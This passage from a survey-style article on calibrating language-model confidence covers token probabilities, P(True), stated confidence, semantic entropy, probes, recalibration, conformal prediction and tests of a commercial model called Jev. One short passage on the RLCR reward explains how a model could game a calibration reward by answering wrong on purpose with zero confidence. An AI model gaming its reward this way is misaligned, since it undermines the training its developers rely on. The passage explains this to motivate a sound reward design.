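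High robustness and stability are easy to achieve, since a method that always states the same number scores 1 on both. Sensitivity is more informative, but it doesn't check whether confidence moved in the right direction, because that would require labels. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster that stated 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, higher than that of most real methods. A probe that reads only the question gives every answer to it the same confidence, so its sensitivity was 0.00 on both SciQ and PopQA, yet it was among the best methods in their combined ranking.

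## Where a language model's confidence score comes from

Every measure of calibration requires a confidence number, but a language model normally outputs only text. Researchers have five main ways to get a confidence number for that text.

| Source | Score | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Almost none | Token probabilities |
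| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a second query asks whether the answer is correct | One short query | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model writes | A few tokens, or one query | Text only |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | How far several sampled answers share a meaning | Often ten or more answers, plus comparing them | Text only |
| Probe | Output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations | Almost none, once fitted | Internal activations |

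Access often decides the matter, since many companies offer their models as online services that return only text.

The question "In which city did the Lumière brothers shoot their first film?" can serve as an example for all five. The correct answer is Lyon, but Paris, where they held their first paid public screening, is a tempting mistake.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

If an answer y to a question x consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the model gives it the probability

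P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The program computes these factors anyway while it writes the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal built into a model.

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of one exact wording. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as a one-token answer, and gives the three tokens of "It was Paris" probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7. The longer answer makes the same claim, but its probability is only 0.19. A common remedy is to take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.57. It removes the automatic penalty for length, but the mean still includes the probabilities of "It" and "was", which have nothing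 to do with the choice of city.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) measured how well different scores pick out poor answers of different lengths. They used two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and rated each score on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random.

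| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (product) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Average agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Token probability is the best of the four on the shortest answers but loses most of its value on the longest. Length may not fully explain the drop, because short and long answers came largely from different tasks, such as multiple-choice exams and school mathematics problems.

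The text before the answer also changes the score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that models had already given and recomputed their token probabilities after different prompts. The average score (a geometric mean) was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, but 0.149 after the bare question.

### Asking whether the answer is true

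Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. A second query shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is

C = P("True" | question, answer, request to judge it)

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) labels "True" as option A and reads the probability of the token "A", while *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True". If token probabilities aren't available, a researcher can repeat the query and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses this as one of its two versions of the method.

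P(True) rates an answer's correctness rather than its wording, so "Paris" and "It was Paris" should get similar scores. Its typical failure is that models tend to affirm whatever answer they are given. When Estienne and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a multiple-choice exam, its P(True) was barely more useful than a constant confidence of 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

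Later tests of P(True) gave conflicting results. According to Vashurin and colleagues, Kadavath's team found it better than token probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters. In their own tests it was mostly no better than random, and they suggest that their models were too small. Size can't be the full explanation, because P(True) was clearly the best of three scores for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model that Estienne and colleagues tested on trivia. Vashurin and colleagues used base models, which may be bad at this task because they aren't trained to follow instructions.

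A method can also beat token probability and still perform poorly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports Brier scores for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a set of science exam questions. P(True) scored 0.36 or 0.37, depending on the prompt, while length-averaged token probability scored 0.43 and the summed version scored 0.58. Always stating 0.5 would have given a better score of 0.25.

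### Confidence in the model's own words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. With a widely used prompt from Tian and colleagues (2023), the model replies with both its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Other prompts give the model its finished answer and request a confidence score for it.

The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses a confidence scale from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). A score on this scale may not match the model's probability of being right. For example, a model undecided between Paris and Lyon might reasonably answer 0, though its chance of being right could be about 0.5.

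Models also signal low confidence by hedging or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. When they answered, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

The confidence scores that language models state tend to be high and close together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits AI agents that answer questions, including in a condition where the evidence is buried. In that condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of its 123 answers. Its average stated confidence for those 118 answers was 98.4%, but 81.4% of them were correct.

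A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the answer it accompanies. When Kim and Kang replaced a model's answer with one they supplied, the stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It was also biased towards the model's own wrong answers.

### Sampling the answer again

Suppose a model answers the Lumière question ten times. Seven answers say Paris, two say Lyon and one says Nice, all in different words. A program that looks for identical text would find no agreement, so the answers first have to be grouped by meaning. A common method uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies another, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This gives groups of seven, two and one.

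Self-consistency is the probability that a second, independently sampled answer agrees with the first. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, seven mean "Paris", two mean "Lyon" and one means something else. If the system returns "Paris", the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. If the returned answer is one of the ten, only the other nine count, and the estimate is 6/9 = 0.67. The estimate for "Lyon" is 0.2. Some methods instead average the agreement over all pairs of samples, scoring a pair 1 if the two answers have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. The ten-by-ten table of pairs then contains 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 ones, so the average is 0.54.

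Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If p_k is the share of answers in group k,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, this example would also score 2.30. Kuhn and colleagues proposed the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. Token probabilities, when available, can replace the counts used to calculate p_k. Either way, the entropy describes the question as a whole, so "Paris" and "Lyon" get the same score.

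In this example the model repeats the same mistake, so the wrong answer has a self-consistency of 0.7 and the right one 0.2. This is the typical failure of all sampling methods. Drawing more samples would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model repeats an answer. If the true rate is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14. The problem is worse near 1, where the high-stakes decisions are. A model that gives the same answer 98% of the time will give ten matching answers in 82% of trials, so ten samples can hardly distinguish 0.98 from certainty. Vashurin and colleagues note that sampling also cannot easily score a single claim within a long answer, because other samples may not mention it.

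### A probe on the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, its activations. A basic probe turns one of these lists, h, into a score:

C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe, usually to labelled answers. Scoring a new answer then takes very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service rarely have.

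A probe can read the activations before or after the model answers. Reading them at the end of the question lets a system send low-scoring questions elsewhere before the model writes an answer, but the score can only estimate capability confidence. If the probe reads them at the end of the answer, different answers to the same question, such as "Paris" and "Lyon", can get different scores.

A probe learns whatever separated right from wrong answers in the questions used to fit it, which may not be knowledge of the answer. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports a related problem in ten language models that were trained, without separate probes, to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Their predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated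 the model's answers were. If probes behave similarly, a probe on unfamiliar questions would give a confident error like "Paris" a high score, just as sampling does.

Activations can also give a score without correctness labels. Some methods measure how far a new input's activations lie from those of typical training examples, so they need some of the training data. Most of these methods did poorly in the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, though the exceptions included a hybrid that also used token probabilities.

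### Comparisons between the sources

Kim and Kang describe earlier comparisons that reached conflicting conclusions. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probability worked better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between samples worked better than stated confidence.

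Kim and Kang's experiment suggests that some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure the scores. They tested five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 pairings of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 questions. They changed the text before the answer but kept the answers, labels and stated confidences fixed.

| Score, averaged over 20 pairings | ECE | AUROC |
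|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but they err in opposite directions. The score taken after the bare question was too low in 18 of the 20 pairings, and the score taken after the original prompt was too high in all 20. In eight pairings, the choice of context changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE. It also changed how the token score ranked the answers, with a higher AUROC after the original prompt in every pairing.

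Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Adding a request for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was alone enough to remove stated confidence's average advantage in AUROC. The effect of context also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A claim that one source beats another therefore means little unless researchers report the exact prompts.

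Which method works best also depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues tested post-trained versions of their two models and GPT-4o-mini, using only the models' text output. Sampling methods did better than stated confidence and P(True) on trivia and on questions about a conversation. Stated confidence did best on a multiple-choice exam, where answers are one letter long and samples can't differ much.

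Goloburda and colleagues tested more capable models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, and found smaller differences. On clear questions with a single answer, token probability scored 0.580, semantic entropy 0.589 and stated confidence 0.611, on the scale used in the table of answer lengths. The best of their 16 methods, at 0.644, combined token probabilities with the meanings of sampled answers. They didn't test probes. Stated confidence tended to improve with model size, so results from small models probably understate how well it works in the largest ones. However, its score fell more than that of any other method on questions with several correct answers.

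### How well calibrated current models are as released

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

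Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on a test of factual knowledge. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero, so 0.57 could mean 57% right and none wrong, or 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. It also doesn't measure whether answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

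The best-known leaderboard with calibration figures is for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence score, and the leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The two oldest results below come from Scale AI, and the other three come from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results of February 2026.

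| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 34 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 |

The three newest models are much more accurate than o3 but have larger calibration errors. However, the exam makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. This filter kept those models' confident mistakes and removed their confident correct answers. Some of the answer key may also be wrong, and FutureHouse, an outside group, estimated that this could affect about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

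The same model can score very differently on another test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores stated confidence on a small private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

More accurate models aren't always better calibrated on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus was only 41% accurate. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model, but its ECE was 0.27. At the highest level of stated confidence, which matters most for deciding when to trust a model, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12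 for Gemini 3.1.

Of the more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as overconfident when the evidence was not buried, with an average confidence of 98.5% in its top confidence group and 82.9% of those answers correct. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried and mildly overconfident when it was. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state its chance for each, and then attempt them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. So even on open problems, the forecasts had some value as a ranking, though not necessarily as probabilities.

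### From a score to a probability

Once a probe has been fitted, all five sources can score a new answer without a label. Even if the score lies between 0 and 1, it isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is correct.

Semantic entropy shows the difference most clearly, because it can be greater than 1. *BaseCal* (2026) has to rescale it before calculating an ECE. In the Lumière example, dividing the entropy H by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 0.80/2.30 = 0.65. Another natural choice, e^−H, gives 0.45. With ten samples per question, both formulas rank questions in the same order and so have the same AUROC, but their confidences in this example differ by 20 percentage points. The samples alone are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

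Vashurin and colleagues compare several ways to convert a model's raw scores into confidence scores. Quantile scaling uses only the raw scores and replaces each with its rank among the others. An answer in the middle of the ranking therefore gets about 0.5, whether the model is right on 95% of the questions or on 30%. To make the number reflect answer quality, Vashurin and colleagues fit the conversion to answers they had already scored against a reference, which requires labels.

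The alternative is to assume a connection between the score and accuracy. For example, reading a self-consistency of 0.7 as a 70% chance of being correct assumes that the model is right as often as it agrees with itself. For the Lumière question, that would give the wrong city a 70% chance. The assumption might still hold on average over many questions, but we can't tell from the agreement between samples whether it does.

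## What labelled data add, and where their effect stops

With labels, a researcher can measure directly how often answers with a given score are right. If answers with a self-consistency of 0.7 are right 55% of the time in a labelled sample, the researcher can replace 0.7 with 0.55. Scores rarely repeat exactly, so most methods fit a curve that turns any score into a probability.

### Fitting a curve from score to probability

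Suppose a model gives the scores 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 to 50 labelled answers each. The average score is 0.835, but only 137 of the 200 answers (68.5%) are correct.

Temperature scaling corrects the scores with a single fitted number, the temperature τ. It first converts each score s into log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which are 0 at a score of 0.5 and grow without limit as the score approaches 1. It then divides the log-odds by τ and converts the result back into a probability:

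C = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ))

A program tries different values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest log score on the labelled answers, which here is about 2.5. A score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39. Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.55, which converts back to a confidence of 0.64. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a version that chooses τ to minimise the expected calibration error (ECE) instead.

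Platt scaling fits a slope a and a constant b, and replaces z/τ with az + b. Changing b raises or lowers all the confidences together. Platt scaling also works on scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy, if z stands for the raw score. In this example the best fit is a = 0.477 and b = −0.227.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It starts from the observed accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose accuracies are in the wrong order. The answers scored 0.60 were right 56% of the time and those scored 0.80 only 52%, so it pools them and gives both 54/100 = 0.54.

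| Raw score | Correct, of 50 | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 28 (56%) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 26 (52%) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 38 (76%) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 45 (90%) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The results are similar here, but the methods have different weaknesses. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a model that gives 0.99 to answers that are right 30% of the time. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it also fits chance variation. If all 50 answers with a score of 0.99 had been correct, it would have returned a confidence of exactly 1, although 50 correct answers only rule out error rates above about 6%.

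Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope, and isotonic regression cannot move a wrong answer below a right one that had a lower score. The first two leave the AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties, so better discrimination requires a better score.

### Using labels to build the score itself

A supervised probe can rank answers better because it learns from labels which features of the model's activations go with correct answers. The fitting program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a confidence for every labelled answer, and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the log score. A probe may have several thousand weights, one for each number it reads. With only 1,000 labelled answers, the program can usually find weights that separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly but may be useless on new questions. Researchers therefore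 penalise large weights or stop the fitting early.

A developer can also fine-tune the model to write its confidence in words or numbers. The model should learn to write numbers like 0.7, but labels only mark answers as right or wrong, so the developer needs another way to set the targets. In uncertainty distillation, which Hager and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer samples many answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and uses labels and isotonic regression to convert each group's share of the samples into a probability. The developer then trains the model to write the answer together with that probability. After training, the model needs to write only one answer per question.

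Labels can also damage calibration if they are used only to improve accuracy. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and the language model Llama3-8B during training. In all three, calibration error reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Ordinary training rewards the model for moving the probability of the right answer towards 1 on every question, including those where uncertainty was justified. Their remedy keeps a copy of the early model and penalises later versions for departing from its probabilities. Choosing which early version to keep also requires labelled questions.

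### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each against the answer key, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues published in 2025, adds a Brier-score reward to the usual reward for being correct. With Z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total (plus a constant) is

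R = Z + 1 − (C − Z)²

The Z at the front matters. Without it, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 and collect the full reward of 1. With it, a model that has probability p of being right and states p earns on average

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

This is at least the 1 the model could get by being wrong on purpose, and it rises with p, so the model gains from being both accurate and honest.

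The log score is also proper, but it doesn't combine as well with a correctness reward. Suppose the reward is Z plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 gets a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success gets 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. Giving correctness more weight helps on that question, but on hard enough questions the deliberate mistake still gets a higher reward. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

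Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the right training target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so the target should be the share of its attempts that succeed. After reasoning, the target should be whether the answer it reached is correct. Yang and colleagues call the first kind of confidence capability confidence and the second response confidence.

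In earlier methods, the model states one confidence per attempt. In RLCR, COREA and DCPO, it does so after answering. RLCR trains that confidence on whether the answer is correct, COREA on the success rate of the whole group of attempts, and DCPO on a mixture of the two. In CoCA, the model states its confidence before answering. In CALIBER, it does so both before and after, and each confidence has its own training target. Finlay and colleagues compared these combinations of timing and target under the same training procedure, which removes many other differences between the methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE on mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than that of the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

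### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead uses labels to produce a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often, on average, the set contains the right one.

A researcher with a target of 90% on a multiple-choice test collects 99 labelled questions and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. In general, with n labelled questions and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

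If the threshold is 0.83, the set for a new question contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two options.

The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. When it is, the set contains the right option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although inaccurate probabilities make the sets larger.

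If users ask harder questions than the researcher collected, the model will tend to give the right option less probability, and the sets will miss it more than 10% of the time. *Calibrated interval semantics*, a page in the documentation for Calibrated Explanations, a software package for such methods, lists exchangeability among its assumptions and gives no unconditional guarantee when the data shift, drift over time or come from an adversary. Researchers can sometimes correct for a known shift by reweighting the labelled questions, but this requires further assumptions.

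Even with exchangeable questions, the 90% is an average over questions. The sets might contain the right answer for 99% of cardiology questions and 81% of dermatology questions, and the guarantee would still hold for an equal mix of the two. It also doesn't mean that a set with a single answer has a 90% chance of being right, because larger sets may contain the right answer more often. The figure is also an average over possible collections of labelled questions. With 99 labelled questions, the true rate for a particular collection typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

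A stricter target needs more labels. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled questions. With fewer, the rank the formula requires is higher than the number of scores, so the only set guaranteed to meet the target is the set of all possible answers. Nobody can list every possible answer to an open-ended question. Mbacke and colleagues cite methods that build sets of sampled responses instead, but these still need a confidence score to decide which responses to keep.

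### The case for using labels, and how many it takes

Mbacke and colleagues argue that researchers seeking label-free confidence often overlook labels that already exist. Companies rarely deploy a model without testing it on a representative labelled set, and in practice even a label-free score needs such a test before anyone relies on it. Mbacke and colleagues therefore propose using that set to improve the confidence scores as well.

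One method needs only text output from the model. For each new question, it finds the most similar questions in a labelled reference set and records how similar they are and whether the model answered them correctly. It feeds this information, along with any existing confidence scores, into a small classifier that predicts whether the new answer is correct. The classifiers consistently did better than the existing scores across several datasets and models. But the best type of classifier differed between tasks, so choosing one also requires labelled data.

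They also argue on theoretical grounds that extra informative features can't make calibration worse. This is true of an ideal classifier that outputs the exact probability of a correct answer given those features, but a classifier fitted to a few hundred labels can get worse when features are added. In their own experiments, adding long numerical descriptions of the questions gave no consistent improvement, and they suspect that such features need a larger training set.

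Simple corrections need few labels. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, fitted a temperature to the output of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability. Fifty labels lowered the median ECE on held-out messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. The temperature is a single number, so a few labels can estimate it about as accurately as needed. Some of the remaining error is chance, since even perfectly calibrated confidences would get an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04 on about 1,000 answers. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, suggests that a few hundred labels can be enough for Platt scaling.

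Training the model itself takes far more. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, the training sets had roughly 10,000 to 100,000 questions.

The number of mistakes among the labelled answers matters as well as the number of labels. If a model is right 99% of the time, 300 labelled answers contain about three mistakes, too few to learn what its mistakes have in common. A deployer who follows Mbacke and colleagues also has to divide the 300 labels among the classifier, the reference set and the test, which leaves perhaps 100 to check the result. A test of that size is enough to notice a large error in the middle of the confidence scale, but not to rule out rare errors at the top.

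### Away from the training questions

Methods trained on labels do best on questions like those they were trained on. Finlay and colleagues tested CALIBER on three sets unlike its mathematics training problems: GPQA (expert-written science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). It had the best ECE and Brier score on GPQA and TriviaQA, and was competitive on SimpleQA. Matching the target to the moment when the model states its confidence lowered calibration error on all three sets. This is good evidence for matched targets, but CALIBER was compared with other trained methods, and it could be the best of them and still be poorly calibrated.

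Yax and colleagues examined what a model learns from such training. They used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they trained a small set of added weights and a linear probe to predict the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question (the probability it gives to the right option) before it answered. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and no topic appeared in both the training and test sets.

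The training worked by the usual measure, which is the correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions. The models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 before training, and the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 afterwards.

Yax and colleagues then compared the confidence with the concentration of the model's answers, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a concentration of 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01 if the favoured option is wrong.

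On the medical test questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence was much too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing right. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

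The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions were much more like their training questions. The arithmetic test topics were between the training topics in difficulty, while medicine and science had test topics as distinct as ophthalmology and philosophy. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed concentration on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence was to concentration and the further it was from accuracy. The correlation was moderate, at 0.49, so distance explains only part of the difference.

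Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning. The models first learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which works on any subject. Later they learn how well they do on particular topics, which an outside observer could also learn by watching them, and this doesn't carry over to other topics. A false belief may also look the same inside the model as a true one if the model holds both equally firmly. No amount of training on other subjects would then help a probe tell them apart.

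The experiments covered only fairly small, compressed models that answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models might do better. But Yax and colleagues chose the training and test topics so that the models were about equally accurate on both. Questions in real use may be harder than the training questions, and a method could then become overconfident even if it still ranked answers as well as before.

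If the result holds more widely, labels from one subject are of limited use for another. Concentration was the part of the learned confidence that carried over to new subjects, and a user can estimate it without labels by sampling the model several times. The part that depended on labels worked only on questions similar to the labelled ones. A probe trained only on easy questions would have to overcome the same limit.

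### One calibration for every user

Users wouldn't need their own labels if the maker of a model could calibrate it once for everybody. TypeSafe made a claim of this kind when it released Jev on 14 September 2026. The user supplies some text and a question with fixed options, and Jev returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, describes Jev's training as "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) promises calibrated probabilities with every answer.

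The announcement defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a definition of discrimination. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that TypeSafe has published no calibration metrics. Islam adds that the announcement uses larger models' predictions as its reference, and agreement with another model doesn't show that either is right.

Molas objects that no model can be calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on the user's data, as it did at the two clinics described earlier. If two companies receive different mixes of email, Jev gives both the same spam probability for the same message and prompt, and that probability may be calibrated for only one of them. Molas still considers Jev useful to people without training data, but would use its outputs only for ranking until the user has recalibrated them.

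Outside tests have found Jev overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In Islam's test, Jev sorted banking messages into 77 customer intents with an average confidence of 88.1% but an accuracy of 79.5%. Answers with a confidence between 60% and 70% were right only 44% of the time. Rafe and Das used Jev to extract facts from Texas police reports of road crashes and compared the results with 2,416 human judgements. Its probabilities were not extreme enough, and recalibrating them on the human judgements cut the calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

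The banking messages therefore need a temperature above 1 and the crash reports need one below 1, so no single temperature could correct both. Some of the difference may come from the form of the question, because the banking test asked Jev to choose among many options and the crash study relied heavily on yes-or-no questions. Molas cites an experiment in which Jev's yes-or-no probabilities were much better calibrated than its choices on the same problem. If the form is responsible, TypeSafe could apply a separate correction to each type of question.

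Jev did better at the top of its confidence scale. In Islam's test, it gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Under the earlier costs of 100 for a mistake and 2 for a referral, letting Jev handle these cases would cost 2.50 each on average, slightly more than passing them to a person. With only about 500 such answers, though, the true accuracy could easily be above the 98% needed to break even. For 6.2% of all messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0, so changing the threshold or using its second choice wouldn't recover the correct intent.

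TypeSafe could give Molas a stronger reply than the one in its announcement. His argument assumes that both companies send the same input, but each could describe its own situation in the prompt. Clinic B, for example, could tell the model that about 10% of its patients have the disease. A model that gave the true probability for every possible input, with all the relevant facts included, would be calibrated for any mix of inputs, because an average of correct probabilities is also correct. The user's data would then matter only if they contained information missing from the prompt.

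This reply works only if Jev uses the information in its prompt, and some simple tests suggest that it often doesn't. Molas reports that Jev once gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. In Islam's test of 400 rolls of a fair die, Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. The input in these questions contains everything needed to give the right probability, although few customers will ask Jev about dice.

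In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found a smaller error of the same kind in a test without labelled data. They gave Jev 160 texts, told it that exactly one of three labels applied to each, and asked about the labels one at a time. One in three of these statements is true whichever labels are correct, so calibrated probabilities must average 0.333, but Jev's averaged 0.380. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should also add up to 1, and they missed by 0.064 on average. The open model Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its tokens. TypeSafe's documentation says that answers to separate questions need not be consistent with each other, but a model that gave the true probability for every input would pass both checks.

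It is easier to defend the more modest reply that a customer with no labels has to start from some number, and that Jev's may be closer to the truth than the alternatives. However, Rafe and Das found that one of the two large general-purpose models they tested was already calibrated on the crash reports without correction. TypeSafe could greatly strengthen its case by publishing calibration results for many tasks and question types, so customers could see how Jev did on the tasks most like their own.

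## Unseen, difficult and unfamiliar questions, and why test sets run out

According to Hager and colleagues, supervised confidence methods rely on questions that are unseen and difficult. These are separate properties. A question is unseen if the model's training data did not contain it together with its answer, and difficult if the model often gets it wrong. Unfamiliarity matters just as much, and a question is unfamiliar if it is unlike those in the calibration set.

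A question can be unseen, difficult or unfamiliar without being the other two. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams, and Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on one of the six. Those questions were probably too recent to be in its training data, but they weren't difficult for it, and they would be familiar to a method fitted on last year's exams. An obscure politician's date of birth may appear once in a model's training data, and the model may still get it wrong. That question is difficult but not unseen, and it's familiar if the calibration set contains many questions about other people's birthdays. "What is the capital of France?" is unfamiliar to a probe fitted only on arithmetic, but the answer appears many times in any current model's training data, and the model gets it right.

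### What a calibration set needs

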